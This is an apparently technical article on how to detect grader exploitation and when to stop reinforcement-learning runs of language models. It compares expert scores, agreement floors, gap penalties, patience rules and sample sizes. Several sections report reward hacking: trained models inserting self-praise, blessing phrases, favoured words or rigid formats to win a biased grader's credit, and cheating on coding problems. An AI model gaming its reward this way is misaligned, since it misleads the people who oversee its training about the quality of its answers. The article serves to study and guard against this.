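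| Subject | Grader | Agreement with panel before training | False credits before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 75.8% | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

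The rate clearly separates the two graders, but it is a poor guide to when to stop a run, because quality can rise while the rate is high. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's score rose from 24.6% to 37.9% by step 250, although the rate was already 39% at the first checkpoint. In the science run, the score rose from 30.2% to 35.7% over the same steps, although the rate started at 63%.

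The reason is the same one that made checkpoint B better than A. The rate covers only new credits, and the false ones do not cancel the real ones. It also leaves out criteria that the answers have stopped meeting. Suppose that early in training the grader credits 100 new criteria, 60 of them falsely, and the answers stop meeting 10 others. The rate is 60%, and the answers meet 30 more criteria than before. Later, the grader credits 20 new criteria, 13 of them falsely, and the answers stop meeting 12 others. The rate has risen only to 65%, but the answers now meet 5 fewer criteria than they did at the start of this later period.

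Results from larger models also suggest that quality can differ even when the rate is similar. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-grader medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, but the panel gave the larger models higher scores.

Some exploited credits may go to better answers. GPT-5.4 described why the grader had erred in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. If a criterion requires three warning signs, an answer that names two and an answer that names none both fail, but most patients would be better off with the first.

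The medical run with the weak grader eventually declined. As an outside check, GPT-4.1 graded every fiftieth step on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The score rose from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. (The paper reports a 25% loss, which doesn't match its scores.) With the strong grader, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but an AI model applied them here, so this evidence also comes from a reference judge.

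The exploitation rate is most useful for repairing a grader, because it points to the criteria that the grader gets wrong. A team choosing between checkpoints needs to know how many criteria the answers meet in total.

### Expert score, agreement floor or penalty

A team can turn these measurements into a decision in three ways. It can choose the checkpoint with the highest expert score. It can choose the highest grader score among checkpoints that keep agreement above some floor. Or it can subtract a penalty from the grader score and choose the checkpoint with the highest value of

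$$\text{grader score} - \lambda \times \text{gap}$$

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest expert score is the natural default, and it doesn't require setting a threshold or deciding how much agreement to give up for a gain in reward. Its main weakness is that expert scores are noisy, but any sound measurement of agreement has the same problem.

In the worked example, an agreement floor selects B only if it is set above 74% and no higher than 83%. A stricter floor selects A, and a looser one selects C. To know that the floor belongs in that range, the team would need the expert scores, which would identify B directly. The team already has those scores, because it can't calculate agreement without the experts' verdicts. A floor uses only how often the grader and the experts differ, and ignores which answers are better.

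Disagreement that has nothing to do with training also affects an agreement floor. Suppose the grader misreads the same 5% of criteria at every checkpoint and wrongly passes them. Agreement is then 5 points lower at every checkpoint, and one that would have cleared the floor may now fail it. The penalty still ranks the checkpoints in the same order, because the error widens the gap by the same amount at each one and so lowers their values equally.

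Limits of this kind make more sense when a team sets them from an earlier measurement of quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes one such method, which Moskovitz and colleagues introduced in 2023. The team first trains without restraint and plots the proxy reward against a gold model's score to find the proxy reward at which the gold score peaks. It then trains again and raises the proxy reward only to that value. This removes the need to measure the gold score repeatedly in the second run, but not in the first.

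Floors and penalties are closely related. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a limit on KL distance can be rewritten as a penalty with a suitable multiplier. Rewriting a floor this way shows the trade-off it implies. In the example, the 85% floor picks A over B, and a penalty does so only if λ is above 1.36. A team with that floor is therefore acting as if reducing the gap by one point were worth more than 1.36 points of grader score, which it may not believe once it sees the figure.

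The penalty has a simple reading at λ = 1:

$$\text{grader score} - 1\times(\text{grader score} - \text{expert score}) = \text{expert score}$$

At λ = 0 the team ignores the experts, and between 0 and 1 it mixes the two scores. Applied to the three checkpoints, different values of λ give these results:

| λ | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 65 | 72 | C |
| 0.5 | 49 | 58.5 | 60 | C |
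| 1 | 48 | 52 | 48 | B |
| 1.5 | 47 | 45.5 | 36 | A |
| 2 | 46 | 39 | 24 | A |

B is the best choice for any λ between 0.64 and 1.36. A team that isn't sure of the right exchange rate can calculate this range for its own checkpoints. If the same checkpoint is best at every value of λ the team considers reasonable, it doesn't need to settle on an exact one.

### Penalising the gap more than once

For λ above 1, the penalty rule amounts to

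$$\text{expert score} - (\lambda-1)\times\text{gap}$$

The expert score already accounts for every false credit that the experts found, so a higher λ penalises the gap a second time. When the experts rate two checkpoints equally, as with A and C, a higher λ ranks the one with the lower grader score first, and a team needs a reason to prefer that checkpoint.

One good reason is that a large gap may accompany harms that the expert score misses. A model that has learned to score well with a careless grader may have become long-winded or vague in ways that no criterion covers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has figures for a rough test. On ordinary HealthBench rubrics, the judge from the grader's family gave the untrained medical model 38.1 and the trained ones 55.8, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave them 26.6 and 32.1. If the first judge stands in for the grader and the second for the experts, the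 gap grew from 11.5 points to 23.7. At λ = 1, the trained models still come out 5.5 points ahead.

But on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which check whether an answer suits the person asking, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the trained models 28.1 points lower. The first judge's score rose by 17.7 points and the gap by 12.2, so with any penalty weight λ above 1.45, the team would have kept the untrained model and avoided a harm that its main rubric missed.

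That value of 1.45 comes from one experiment and two AI judges, and there is no reason to expect it elsewhere. In creative and other writing, the same kind of training raised the study's measure of appropriateness by 16 points, so using a λ calibrated on the medical models could lead a team to reject real improvements there. Once a team can measure a harm, it does better to add that measurement to the expert score than to estimate the harm from the grader–expert gap. A higher λ also can't help when the grader and experts correctly apply the same incomplete rubric, because there is no gap to multiply.

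Another reason is doubt about the experts or the judges who replace them. If they share some of the grader's weaknesses, they will miss some false credits, and the measured gap will be too small. If they detect only two-thirds of the true gap, for example, the true gap is 1.5 times the measured one, and λ = 1.5 gives the correct score. The judge from the grader's family measured a loss of 8.2 points where DeepSeek-V4-Pro measured 28.1, which shows that a reference can miss more than a third of the gap.

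Ordinary scatter in expert verdicts, by contrast, makes the measured gap too large about as often as too small, so it is a reason to collect more grades but not to raise λ. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' verdicts almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on balanced F1, which weights passes and fails equally). These figures show that single verdicts are unreliable, but not whether the judge is too generous or too strict.

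In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) represent the proxy reward and the true reward as directions in space and assume that the angle between them is at most θ. The policy (way of choosing actions) that does best under the worst true reward allowed is the one with the highest proxy reward after a penalty proportional to tan θ. This factor is zero when the proxy is certain to be right, 0.18 at 10 degrees, 0.58 at 30 degrees and 1.73 at 60 degrees. These numbers can't serve as values of λ, because the penalty applies to behaviour that points away from the proxy reward rather than to a measured gap. But they support the idea that the penalty should grow with doubt about the grader. The paper suggests estimating θ from expert judgments where these are available.

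Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule from the same assumption and tested it in small artificial worlds, such as grids with a goal in one corner, where they knew the true reward. In every case, the rule prevented the true reward from falling. But it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, with smaller losses when the proxy was close to the true reward. Without the rule, the true reward had fallen after a peak in only 19.3% of the experiments, so most had no decline to prevent. They recommend the method mainly when avoiding a decline is essential.

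In the worked example, raising λ to 1.5 gives up 4 points of expert score, the difference between B and A. A team might accept that loss for a model that gives medical advice without supervision, but it would be hard to justify for a model that drafts text for specialists to correct.

A high λ has an odd side effect when the grader is too strict. The gap is then negative, and multiplying it by more than 1 gives the checkpoint extra points for being underrated. To avoid this, a team can start from the expert score and charge extra only for the part of the gap above a threshold *g*₀:

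$$\text{expert score} - \mu\times\max(\text{gap}-g_0,\ 0)$$

Here μ is the penalty for each point beyond the threshold. With a threshold of 15 points, B has no penalty and C is penalized for 9 points, so B is the better choice whatever the value of μ.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a penalty of this form to limit unsafe answers, with a safety cost in place of the gap. Its theory guarantees that the safety cost exceeds the threshold by at most ε if the penalty weight is at least the maximum reward divided by ε. For a reward between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.05, the weight must be at least 20, high enough that the penalty works almost like a strict limit. In practice, the method uses a fixed, moderate weight, so a large enough gain in reward can outweigh a small excess over the threshold.

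## How large a divergence should trigger a stop?

Penalizing the gap between grader and expert scores is a way to rank checkpoints that experts have already graded, but a team deciding at step 300 whether to continue needs a threshold for stopping. In principle, the right time to stop is when the gap begins to grow faster than the grader score, because the expert score peaks at that point. Simpler rules set a limit on the disagreement itself, but each relies on an assumption that can fail in real runs.

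### Floors, changes and slopes

The simplest rule is a floor, such as stopping when grader–expert agreement falls below 80%. It relies on 80% meaning the same thing for every grader and subject, and it counts disagreement that existed before training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' science run, the weak grader's agreement was below 80% before training began, so this floor would have stopped the run at step 0 and missed a 5.5-point gain in the panel's score. The stronger grader started at 92.1%, so its agreement could have dropped by 12 points without triggering the rule.

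Measuring the change since the starting checkpoint avoids this, because constant disagreement cancels out. But an error in the first measurement affects every later comparison. If agreement at the start is measured 2 points too high by chance, every later loss looks 2 points larger than it is.

The rule also assumes that agreement is highest at the start, which isn't always true. In *RecurSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to judge answers against rubrics. The grader, a copy of the same model updated at every step, scored the judge's reasoning from 0 to 4. On 100 prompts with human-verified labels, the grader gave exactly the right score 21.5% of the time at the start, 48.2% at step 130 and 36.0% at step 200. A rule that stopped training when the grader became worse than at the start would never have fired, even though the trained judge's accuracy against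 physicians' majority verdicts fell from 85.9% to 82.9% between steps 130 and 200. The judge's results on three other held-out tests also fell over those steps.

Comparing each checkpoint with the best one so far would have caught the grader's 12-point decline. But the best measurement so far is often high by chance, which makes ordinary later results look like a decline.

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a fixed limit with a relative one. Its procedure runs in rounds, and the signal is the share *P* of samples that score either 0 or at least 0.99. This measures how extreme the scores are and involves no expert. After round *n*, training stops if

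$$P_n > \max(0.15,\ 2P_{n-1})$$

If the share was 5% in the previous round, the limit is 15%, and if it was 10%, the limit is 20%. Because of the fixed part, a jump from 1% to 3% doesn't trigger a stop. But a share that grew by 90% every round, from 10% to 19%, 36% and 69%, would never reach the limit. The paper also caps the number of rounds at three unless an outside model resets the rubrics, and this cap would catch such a case. The researchers checked the rule only against runs whose outcome they already knew.

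A slope rule stops training when disagreement grows too fast between recent checkpoints. One such rule compares the growth of the gap with the growth of the grader score, which has the advantage of tracking the expert score directly. Slope rules need precise measurements because the difference between neighbouring checkpoints is small and includes the measurement errors of both. A fixed limit on the slope of agreement can also miss a slow decline. With a limit of 1 point per checkpoint, agreement could fall by half a point each time and lose 10 points over 20 checkpoints without triggering a stop.

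A rule that stops training only when the true score falls can also fail if that score never rises. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the proxy reward favoured surface features such as citations and legal jargon. It climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 during training, while the study's true reward stayed near zero. Over the second half of the run, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. A rule that waited for a decline could have let the whole run continue with no real improvement. A team can guard against this by also stopping when the expert score has failed to improve by some minimum amount over a set number of steps.

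### Using two signals

A team can also combine two signals into one index. Liu and colleagues did this with the trained judge's accuracy *A* and the grader's average error *e*, expressed as a fraction of the scoring scale:

$$V = \frac{A + 2(1-e)}{3}$$

The index peaked at 0.742 at step 130 and had fallen to about 0.70 by step 200. Over the same period, the judge's accuracy on the same 100 prompts kept rising, from 73.7% to 75.9%. Choosing by accuracy alone would have selected step 180. Across the four held-out tests, that checkpoint was on average 5.4 points below the best score available on each test, compared with 1.2 points for step 130. The double weight on the grader's error came from a mathematical bound, but any weight between 1.59 and 11.03 led to the same stopping region. In a second run with a different model, choosing by the index or by accuracy gave the same checkpoint, so the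 evidence that the index helps comes from one run.

An index lets a large gain in one signal hide a loss in the other. A joint condition sets a separate limit for each signal and stops training only when both have passed their limits. It is less likely to stop a run because of a harmless oddity in one measurement, but it can't stop the run until the slower signal passes its limit.

### Twelve pairs of thresholds

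Wang and colleagues used a joint condition to identify when reward hacking began in CHERRL, their test environment with planted biases. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on instruction-following tasks from the VerInstruct dataset and medical questions from HealthBench. Each run had one bias, in favour of particular words, a rigid format, blessing phrases or self-praise. The training reward was an AI judge's clean score, plus 0.5 if a second judge found the favoured feature.

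At each step, the researchers calculated the gap between the training reward and the clean score. This gap was 0.10 when 20% of answers had earned the bonus. They also calculated the prevalence, the share of high-scoring answers (training reward of at least 0.99) that matched text patterns for the shortcut, such as a closing remark on how well the answer meets the user's needs. They ignored the prevalence at steps with fewer than 20 high-scoring answers, and smoothed both series by averaging each step with the two before it and the two after. A team applying the rule during training would therefore have to wait two steps for each smoothed value.

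With *G* for the smoothed gap and *M* for the smoothed prevalence, the onset is the first step at which both reach their thresholds:

$$t_{\text{onset}} = \min\{t : G(t)\ge \Delta \ \text{ and }\ M(t)\ge m\}$$

Wang and colleagues combined three values of Δ (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four values of *m* (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), which gave twelve candidate onsets for each run. They took the most frequent one as the reference onset, choosing the earlier step in a tie.

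| Task | Favoured feature | Reference onset (step) | Earliest and latest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid format | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 |

In four of the six runs, all twelve pairs gave onsets within 14 steps of each other. The choice of pair hardly mattered in those runs because the shortcut spread quickly once the model had found it. In the HealthBench run that favoured particular words, prevalence rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. In the format run, prevalence took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, and the loosest and strictest pairs gave onsets 142 steps apart. The format was harder for the model to produce. When the researchers asked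 for each feature directly, Qwen3-4B produced the format in 66% of attempts and each of the other features in at least 95%.

A team can run the same kind of sweep on its own past runs. If plausible thresholds all give nearly the same stopping point, the team can pick one from the middle of the range. If the stopping points are spread widely, the decline was gradual, and the expert scores between the earliest and latest of them are a better guide than any threshold.

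CHERRL's numbers themselves shouldn't be copied. A threshold on the gap depends on how strongly the grader favours the shortcut. With a bonus of 1.0, a gap of 0.10 would appear when 10% of answers had the feature, but with a bonus of 0.3 it would take 33%. Nobody knows the size of the bonus in a real grader, or which text patterns to search for. (Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for unknown shortcuts in training logs.)

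The reference would also be less exact in a real run. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This error doesn't affect the gap in CHERRL, because the clean score is part of both scores being compared and cancels out. With a real grader, the gap would include the reference's errors. If those errors were all in the same direction and averaged 0.095, they would shift the gap by as much as the threshold.

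The onset is also not necessarily the best place to stop. The joint condition doesn't depend on whether the clean score has started to fall, and the timing of the onset predicted the damage poorly. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. The run with the earliest onset, at step 68, ended at 43.2, slightly above the untrained model. The self-praise run, with onset at step 460, ended at 36.1.

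### Why a fixed number of steps won't do

Stopping every run at the same step could work badly, though it would take much less work than measuring disagreement. In CHERRL, hacking began between step 68 and step 478 in six of the eight settings and never appeared in the other two (blessing phrases on VerInstruct and the rigid format on HealthBench). A limit of 100 steps would have been too late for two runs and would have cut the other six short.

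The variation depends partly on how the bias relates to the task. For each dataset, the onset came earlier when the favoured feature had appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. In those cases, training reinforced the feature along with the good answers. A larger bonus also made the onset earlier. In the HealthBench runs that favoured particular words, prevalence reached 20% at step 139 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 93 with 0.5 and at step 80 with 1.0.

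Even repeats of the same run can go wrong at different times. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems that gave the model a way to cheat. It identified cheating with automatic tests and rules, without experts or a rubric grader. It defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers cheated, a much later alarm than CHERRL's threshold of 15% to 30% of high-scoring answers.

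For each of eight training recipes, the researchers repeatedly split ten runs into two groups of five and used the median onset of cheating in one group to predict the median in the other. The predictions were off by 23.5% on average, or 47 steps for an expected onset at step 200, even though the runs of each recipe used the same model, data and settings. Changing the order of the training problems had a larger effect. Cheating began 96.6% later on average with orders chosen to delay it than with four ordinary orders. A stopping point from an earlier run can therefore help a team decide when to start grading more often, but it is too imprecise to replace the grading.

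### Deriving a threshold from an angle

The thresholds above come from judgment or past runs, but Karwowski and colleagues derived one mathematically from θ, the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward. They studied agents that choose actions in a finite set of states and earn a reward for each choice.

They describe an agent's policy by its occupancy measure η. This is a list with one number for each combination of state and action, giving how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later steps counting for less. The expected total reward is then a weighted sum:

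$$J_R(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\eta^{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

In the simplest case, a model answers one question by choosing among three fixed replies. Its occupancy measure is the three probabilities, say 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the replies earn rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, the expected reward is 0.48. We can picture the policy as a point in space and the reward as an arrow. Training on a reward moves the point in the direction of its arrow.

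The point can't move in every direction, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Adding 0.1 to the reward for all three replies would therefore raise every policy's score equally, without changing their ranking. Karwowski and colleagues remove the parts of each reward that don't affect the ranking by projecting the reward onto the directions in which the policy can move. They write the projected proxy reward as *M*R₁, and θ is the angle between the projected proxy and true rewards. If θ is zero, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

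Suppose that one training update moves the policy at an angle φ to the proxy reward. The proxy reward then rises by cos φ times its norm (the length of its arrow) per unit of distance moved. The angle between the movement and the true reward could be as large as φ + θ. The true reward can fall only if that angle exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as saying that cos φ is less than sin θ. Their Corollary 1 turns this into a stopping rule. Training stops at the first update for which

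$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta^{\pi_{i+1}}-\eta^{\pi_i}\rVert}<\sin\theta\,\lVert M R_1\rVert$$

and the team keeps πᵢ, the policy from before that update. The left side is the slope, or the gain in proxy reward per unit of policy movement.

Take θ = 30 degrees and a norm of 1, so that the threshold is sin 30° = 0.5. If three successive updates have slopes of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.45, the first two pass. The third is below 0.5, so training stops and the team keeps the policy that the second update produced. (The printed pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round. It continues while the slope is *at most* the threshold, which in this example would stop training before the first and best update.)

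The choice of θ has a large effect on the outcome for these three slopes.

| Assumed θ | Threshold | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17 | All three updates pass |
| 30° | 0.50 | Training stops after two updates |
| 45° | 0.71 | Training stops after one update |
| 70° | 0.94 | Training never starts |

The example also shows how cautious the rule is. At θ = 30 degrees, it rejects the third update to avoid a possible loss of up to 0.06 in true reward per unit of distance, even though the update could have produced a gain of up to 0.84.

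If the slope falls steadily during training, the policy at the stopping point has the best worst-case true reward of any policy on the training path. The slope falls steadily for an idealised method that always moves in the direction of fastest improvement. With other methods, the rule still prevents a decline but may stop at a worse point.

### What the rule cost in small worlds

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in simulated worlds that included grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, trees, and worlds with random transitions. The rule prevented the drops that otherwise occurred in 19.3% of experiments, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward.

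Losses varied widely around the averages. In the random worlds, the mean loss was about 10% but the median was about 0.1%. In grids with a cliff along one edge, the median loss was over 40%. In some experiments of every type, the rule increased the true reward by stopping training before a serious decline.

Such losses may be acceptable for an agent that acts in the world unsupervised and cannot go back. A team training a language model can usually return to a saved checkpoint, so it has less reason to accept them in exchange for this protection.

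### Estimating the angle

The guarantee holds only if θ is at least as large as the true angle. If a team assumes 20 degrees when the true angle is 45, its threshold is 0.34, and all three updates in the example pass. The third could lower the true reward by 0.31 per unit of distance. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if θ is too small, the result may in the worst case be as bad as having no stopping rule.

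Expert judgment could most easily be used to estimate θ when there is a single question with a fixed set of replies. In that case, cos θ equals the correlation between the two rewards over all possible replies, weighted equally. A 30-degree angle corresponds to a correlation of 0.87, and a 60-degree angle to 0.5. A team could therefore have experts score a sample of replies and correlate their scores with the grader's.

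Random noise in the experts' scores would lower the correlation and make the angle θ look larger than it is. The rule would then stop training too soon, but its guarantee would still hold. Having experts grade only the model's current answers is a more dangerous mistake, because training changes the answers and the estimate of θ could be too small for later ones.

### From small worlds to language models

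No one appears to have published an application of this stopping rule to language models. One obstacle is that the occupancy measure would have more entries than anyone could store, because a state is the whole text so far and an action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Karwowski and colleagues propose estimating occupancy measures from samples but admit that this may be resource-intensive and noisy. Long answers almost never repeat word for word, which would make it hard to measure how far the policy had moved. KL distance is easier to estimate, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

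Later work has used parts of this idea. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses occupancy measures to limit how far a policy can move from a trusted one, but it applies the limit as a penalty during training and has no stopping rule. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stops language model training early when a statistic that detects unusual outputs crosses a threshold, but that threshold is unrelated to θ and carries no guarantee. With GPT-4 as the reference judge, early stopping gave Llama2-7B a higher win rate than a KL penalty did.

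Karwowski and colleagues also sketch a use for their threshold that may suit language models better. When the slope falls below it, the agent can consult an expensive source of information about the true reward, correct the proxy, and continue with a smaller θ instead of stopping for good. They prove that this procedure reaches the best policy if the corrections eventually shrink θ to zero, which would be hard for human experts to achieve.

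A team could still treat any of the thresholds as a signal to pause and have experts grade a larger sample. A false alarm would then take up some expert time instead of ending the run early, so the team could set the threshold low enough to catch a gradual decline.

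## How can a stopping rule tell a real decline from measurement noise?

An expert score is an average over a sample of prompts, so it can fall from one checkpoint to the next even if the model has not got worse. Stopping at the first fall would end many runs too soon, but waiting for certainty could let a real decline continue for a long time. Teams can wait for several bad scores in a row, collect enough grades to make each score precise, or both.

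### Patience rules

A patience rule stops training only after a set number of consecutive bad measurements. The classic paper *Early Stopping* (Prechelt, 1998) studied small neural networks that start to do worse on unseen examples if they train for too long. One of its real error curves, measured on held-out examples, had 16 local minima before performance began to decline seriously at about epoch 400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The best of these minima was at epoch 205. The usual advice was to stop as soon as the held-out error rose, which would have ended training just after the first minimum.

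Prechelt compared 14 stopping rules over 1,296 training runs. One family of these rules checks the error every five epochs, stops training after *s* successive rises, however small, and keeps the version with the lowest error so far. Waiting for eight rises instead of two took about four times as long and lowered the final error by about 4%. The eight-rise rule matched the best result of any rule in 76% of runs, compared with 59% for the two-rise rule. Prechelt recommended stopping early unless such small gains were worth much longer training.

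Many patience rules stop training when the score has set no new best for a given number of checks, rather than when it has fallen several times in a row. The two kinds of rule can give different results when a decline is noisy. A model whose scores run 50, 48, 49, 47, 48, 46 has lost 4 points without ever falling twice in a row. A rule that needs two consecutive falls would let training continue, while a rule that needs five checks without a new best would stop it.

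The best measurement for choosing a checkpoint may differ from the best one for deciding when to stop. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, compared the two uses on image classifiers and small networks for tabular data, using known correct labels as the reference. When training ran to completion, choosing a checkpoint by the metric they cared about, such as accuracy, often worked as well as choosing by validation loss, or better. Using the same metric to decide when to stop as well could lead to worse checkpoints, because training might end before the good ones appeared.

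*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, advises waiting longer than the lag between the training reward and held-out evaluations before stopping a run. A team can measure this lag on its own runs by shifting one curve against the other until they match best. If the lag is 100 steps and the team checks every 25, it should wait for at least five checks. Waiting does not help if the reward is flat because the answers within nearly every group get identical scores, which leaves GRPO little to learn from.

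### EvalStop in simulation

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposed a patience rule for computing clusters that many teams share. The cluster stops a job when its score falls from one evaluation to the next *k* times in a row, with *k* = 2. It then frees the job's processors and keeps the best checkpoint.

The test was a simulation, without real language models, experts or AI judges. Each simulated cluster had 200 jobs, about 160 of them reinforcement-learning runs and the rest other kinds of fine-tuning. In somewhat more than half of the reinforcement-learning runs, the true score peaked 55% to 75% of the way through and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the others, it rose until the end. EvalStop received the true score plus random noise after every 15% of the run.

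EvalStop caught 99.3% of the declining runs (its recall), and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were declining (its precision). Its reported false-positive rate was 1.5%. A rule based on plateaus in the training loss caught only 38.3% of the declining runs.

The reported false-positive rate understates how often the rule stops healthy reinforcement-learning runs. A rule that stopped every reinforcement-learning run would stop all the healthy ones, yet the paper gives it a rate of 64.5% rather than 100%, so the calculation must also include the other fine-tuning jobs, which were easy to leave alone. Dividing by 0.645 gives the approximate rate among healthy reinforcement-learning runs, which is about 2% in the main test. Zhang and colleagues also varied the noise, and the last column here applies the same correction to those results.

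| Noise (standard deviation) | Precision | Recall | Reported false positives | False positives among healthy reinforcement-learning runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 97% | 98% | 3% | 4–5% |
| 0.05 | 91% | 89% | 7% | 11% |
| 0.08 | 85% | 77% | 12% | 18% |
| 0.12 | 81% | 70% | 14% | 22% |

The rule stopped far fewer jobs as *k* increased. With *k* = 1, it stopped 127 jobs, but only about 91 jobs were declining, so at least 36 stops were mistakes. It stopped 93 jobs with *k* = 2, 57 with *k* = 3, and 2 with *k* = 4. A high *k* could hardly work here because each run had about six evaluations, with only two or three after the peak.

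More frequent evaluation saved more computation. Checking after every 5% of a run avoided 24% of the planned computation, compared with 10% for checks every 15% and less than 1% for checks every 30%. Zhang and colleagues do not report false positives for these settings, which is a serious omission because each extra check increases the chance that noise will produce two falls.

### Real declines can be much smaller

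The simulated declines averaged 0.20, much more than the decline in Yang and colleagues' medical run, where the reference judge's score fell by only about 3 points, or 0.03 on the simulation's scale. Detection depends on the size of the fall relative to the noise. EvalStop still did fairly well at a noise level of 0.05, a quarter of the average simulated fall. For a 3-point fall to stand out as clearly, the noise in each reading would have to be three-quarters of a point.

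A slow decline is also harder to tell from noise. Yang and colleagues checked their medical run every 20 steps, so if the 3-point fall was steady, it averaged 0.17 points per check. A comparison of neighbouring checkpoints on 1,000 prompts might have a standard error of 0.7 points, in which case the later checkpoint would score lower 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the model were not changing. A rule that counts consecutive falls would barely distinguish these cases, and checking more often would make the true fall between checks even smaller. Comparing each checkpoint with the one from nine checks earlier would help, because the expected fall would be 1.5 points with about the same standard error.

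EvalStop's healthy runs also rose until the end, while real runs often level off. Suppose the true score is flat and the noise is independent between readings. Three readings can then come in six equally likely orders, and the measured score falls twice in one of them, so the chance of a false alarm from three readings is 1/6.

Ten readings contain eight overlapping sets of three. There are 3,628,800 ways to order ten readings, and 822,041 of them have no two consecutive falls. The chance of at least one pair of consecutive falls is therefore

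$$1-\frac{822{,}041}{3{,}628{,}800}\approx 77\%$$

The amount of noise makes no difference here, because only the order of the readings counts. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint doesn't help either, since an unusually hard set lowers all the readings together. A larger *k* helps, but it protects less as the run gets longer.

| Consecutive falls required | False stop within 7 readings | Within 10 | Within 20 |
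|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 77% | 97% |
| 3 | 14% | 23% | 47% |
| 4 | 2% | 4% | 11% |

A false stop is harmless if the true score would have stayed flat, because all the checkpoints are equally good and the team saves computing time. But stopping lowers the final model's quality when the model was still improving slowly or would have improved again after a plateau. For example, if the true score rises by 0.3 points per check and each reading has 1 point of noise, roughly half of all runs will show two consecutive falls within ten readings. The true score rises by 2.7 points over those ten readings, and a team that stops partway misses the rest of that gain unless it resumes the run.

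Zhang and colleagues assume that noise is independent between checkpoints. They acknowledge that this is an idealisation and that correlated noise would probably cause more false alarms. They say the main test still missing is to replay the rule on real training records.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

More grades make each reading more precise. The two checkpoints should answer the same prompts, so that a hard prompt lowers both scores and much of its effect cancels. Let σ be the standard deviation of scores across prompts, and ρ the correlation between the two checkpoints' scores on the same prompt. If σ is the same for both checkpoints, the per-prompt difference has variance

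$$\sigma_D^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of shared prompts needed to detect a true difference δ:

$$N=\left(\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Here α is the chance of a false alarm, 1 − β is the power (the chance of detecting a real difference), and the *z* values come from the normal distribution. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84.

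If the fall is 3 points, the standard deviation is 0.25 and the correlation is 0.6, all assumed for illustration, then σ_D² is 0.05 and the team needs about 436 prompts. Experts must then grade 872 answers, which takes about 73 hours at five minutes each. If the checkpoints answered different prompts, each would need about 1,090, or 2.5 times as many. Across 40 comparisons of real models on benchmarks with known answers, Kotawala found that pairing reduced the required sample size by a median factor of 2.15.

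| Shared prompts | Smallest fall detected with 80% power | Chance of detecting a 3-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.9 points | 16% |
| 100 | 6.3 points | 27% |
| 300 | 3.6 points | 64% |
| 436 | 3.0 points | 80% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 99% |

A team that grades 50 prompts per checkpoint will usually miss a decline of this size. On the same assumptions, even a test with the 1,000 HealthBench conversations that Mahmoud and colleagues used would detect their 1.6-point decline only about 62% of the time. The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the decline, so detecting a 1-point decline would take nearly 4,000.

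Sample-size calculators can lead users to test too few prompts. Kotawala tested five formulas and software tools and found that three give half the correct number if the user multiplies their result for unpaired groups by 1 − ρ. In the example, this mistake would give 218 prompts. It is safer to compute σ_D directly from the per-prompt differences in a small pilot.

The formula also relies on a normal approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points, a range that would include many expert-graded samples.

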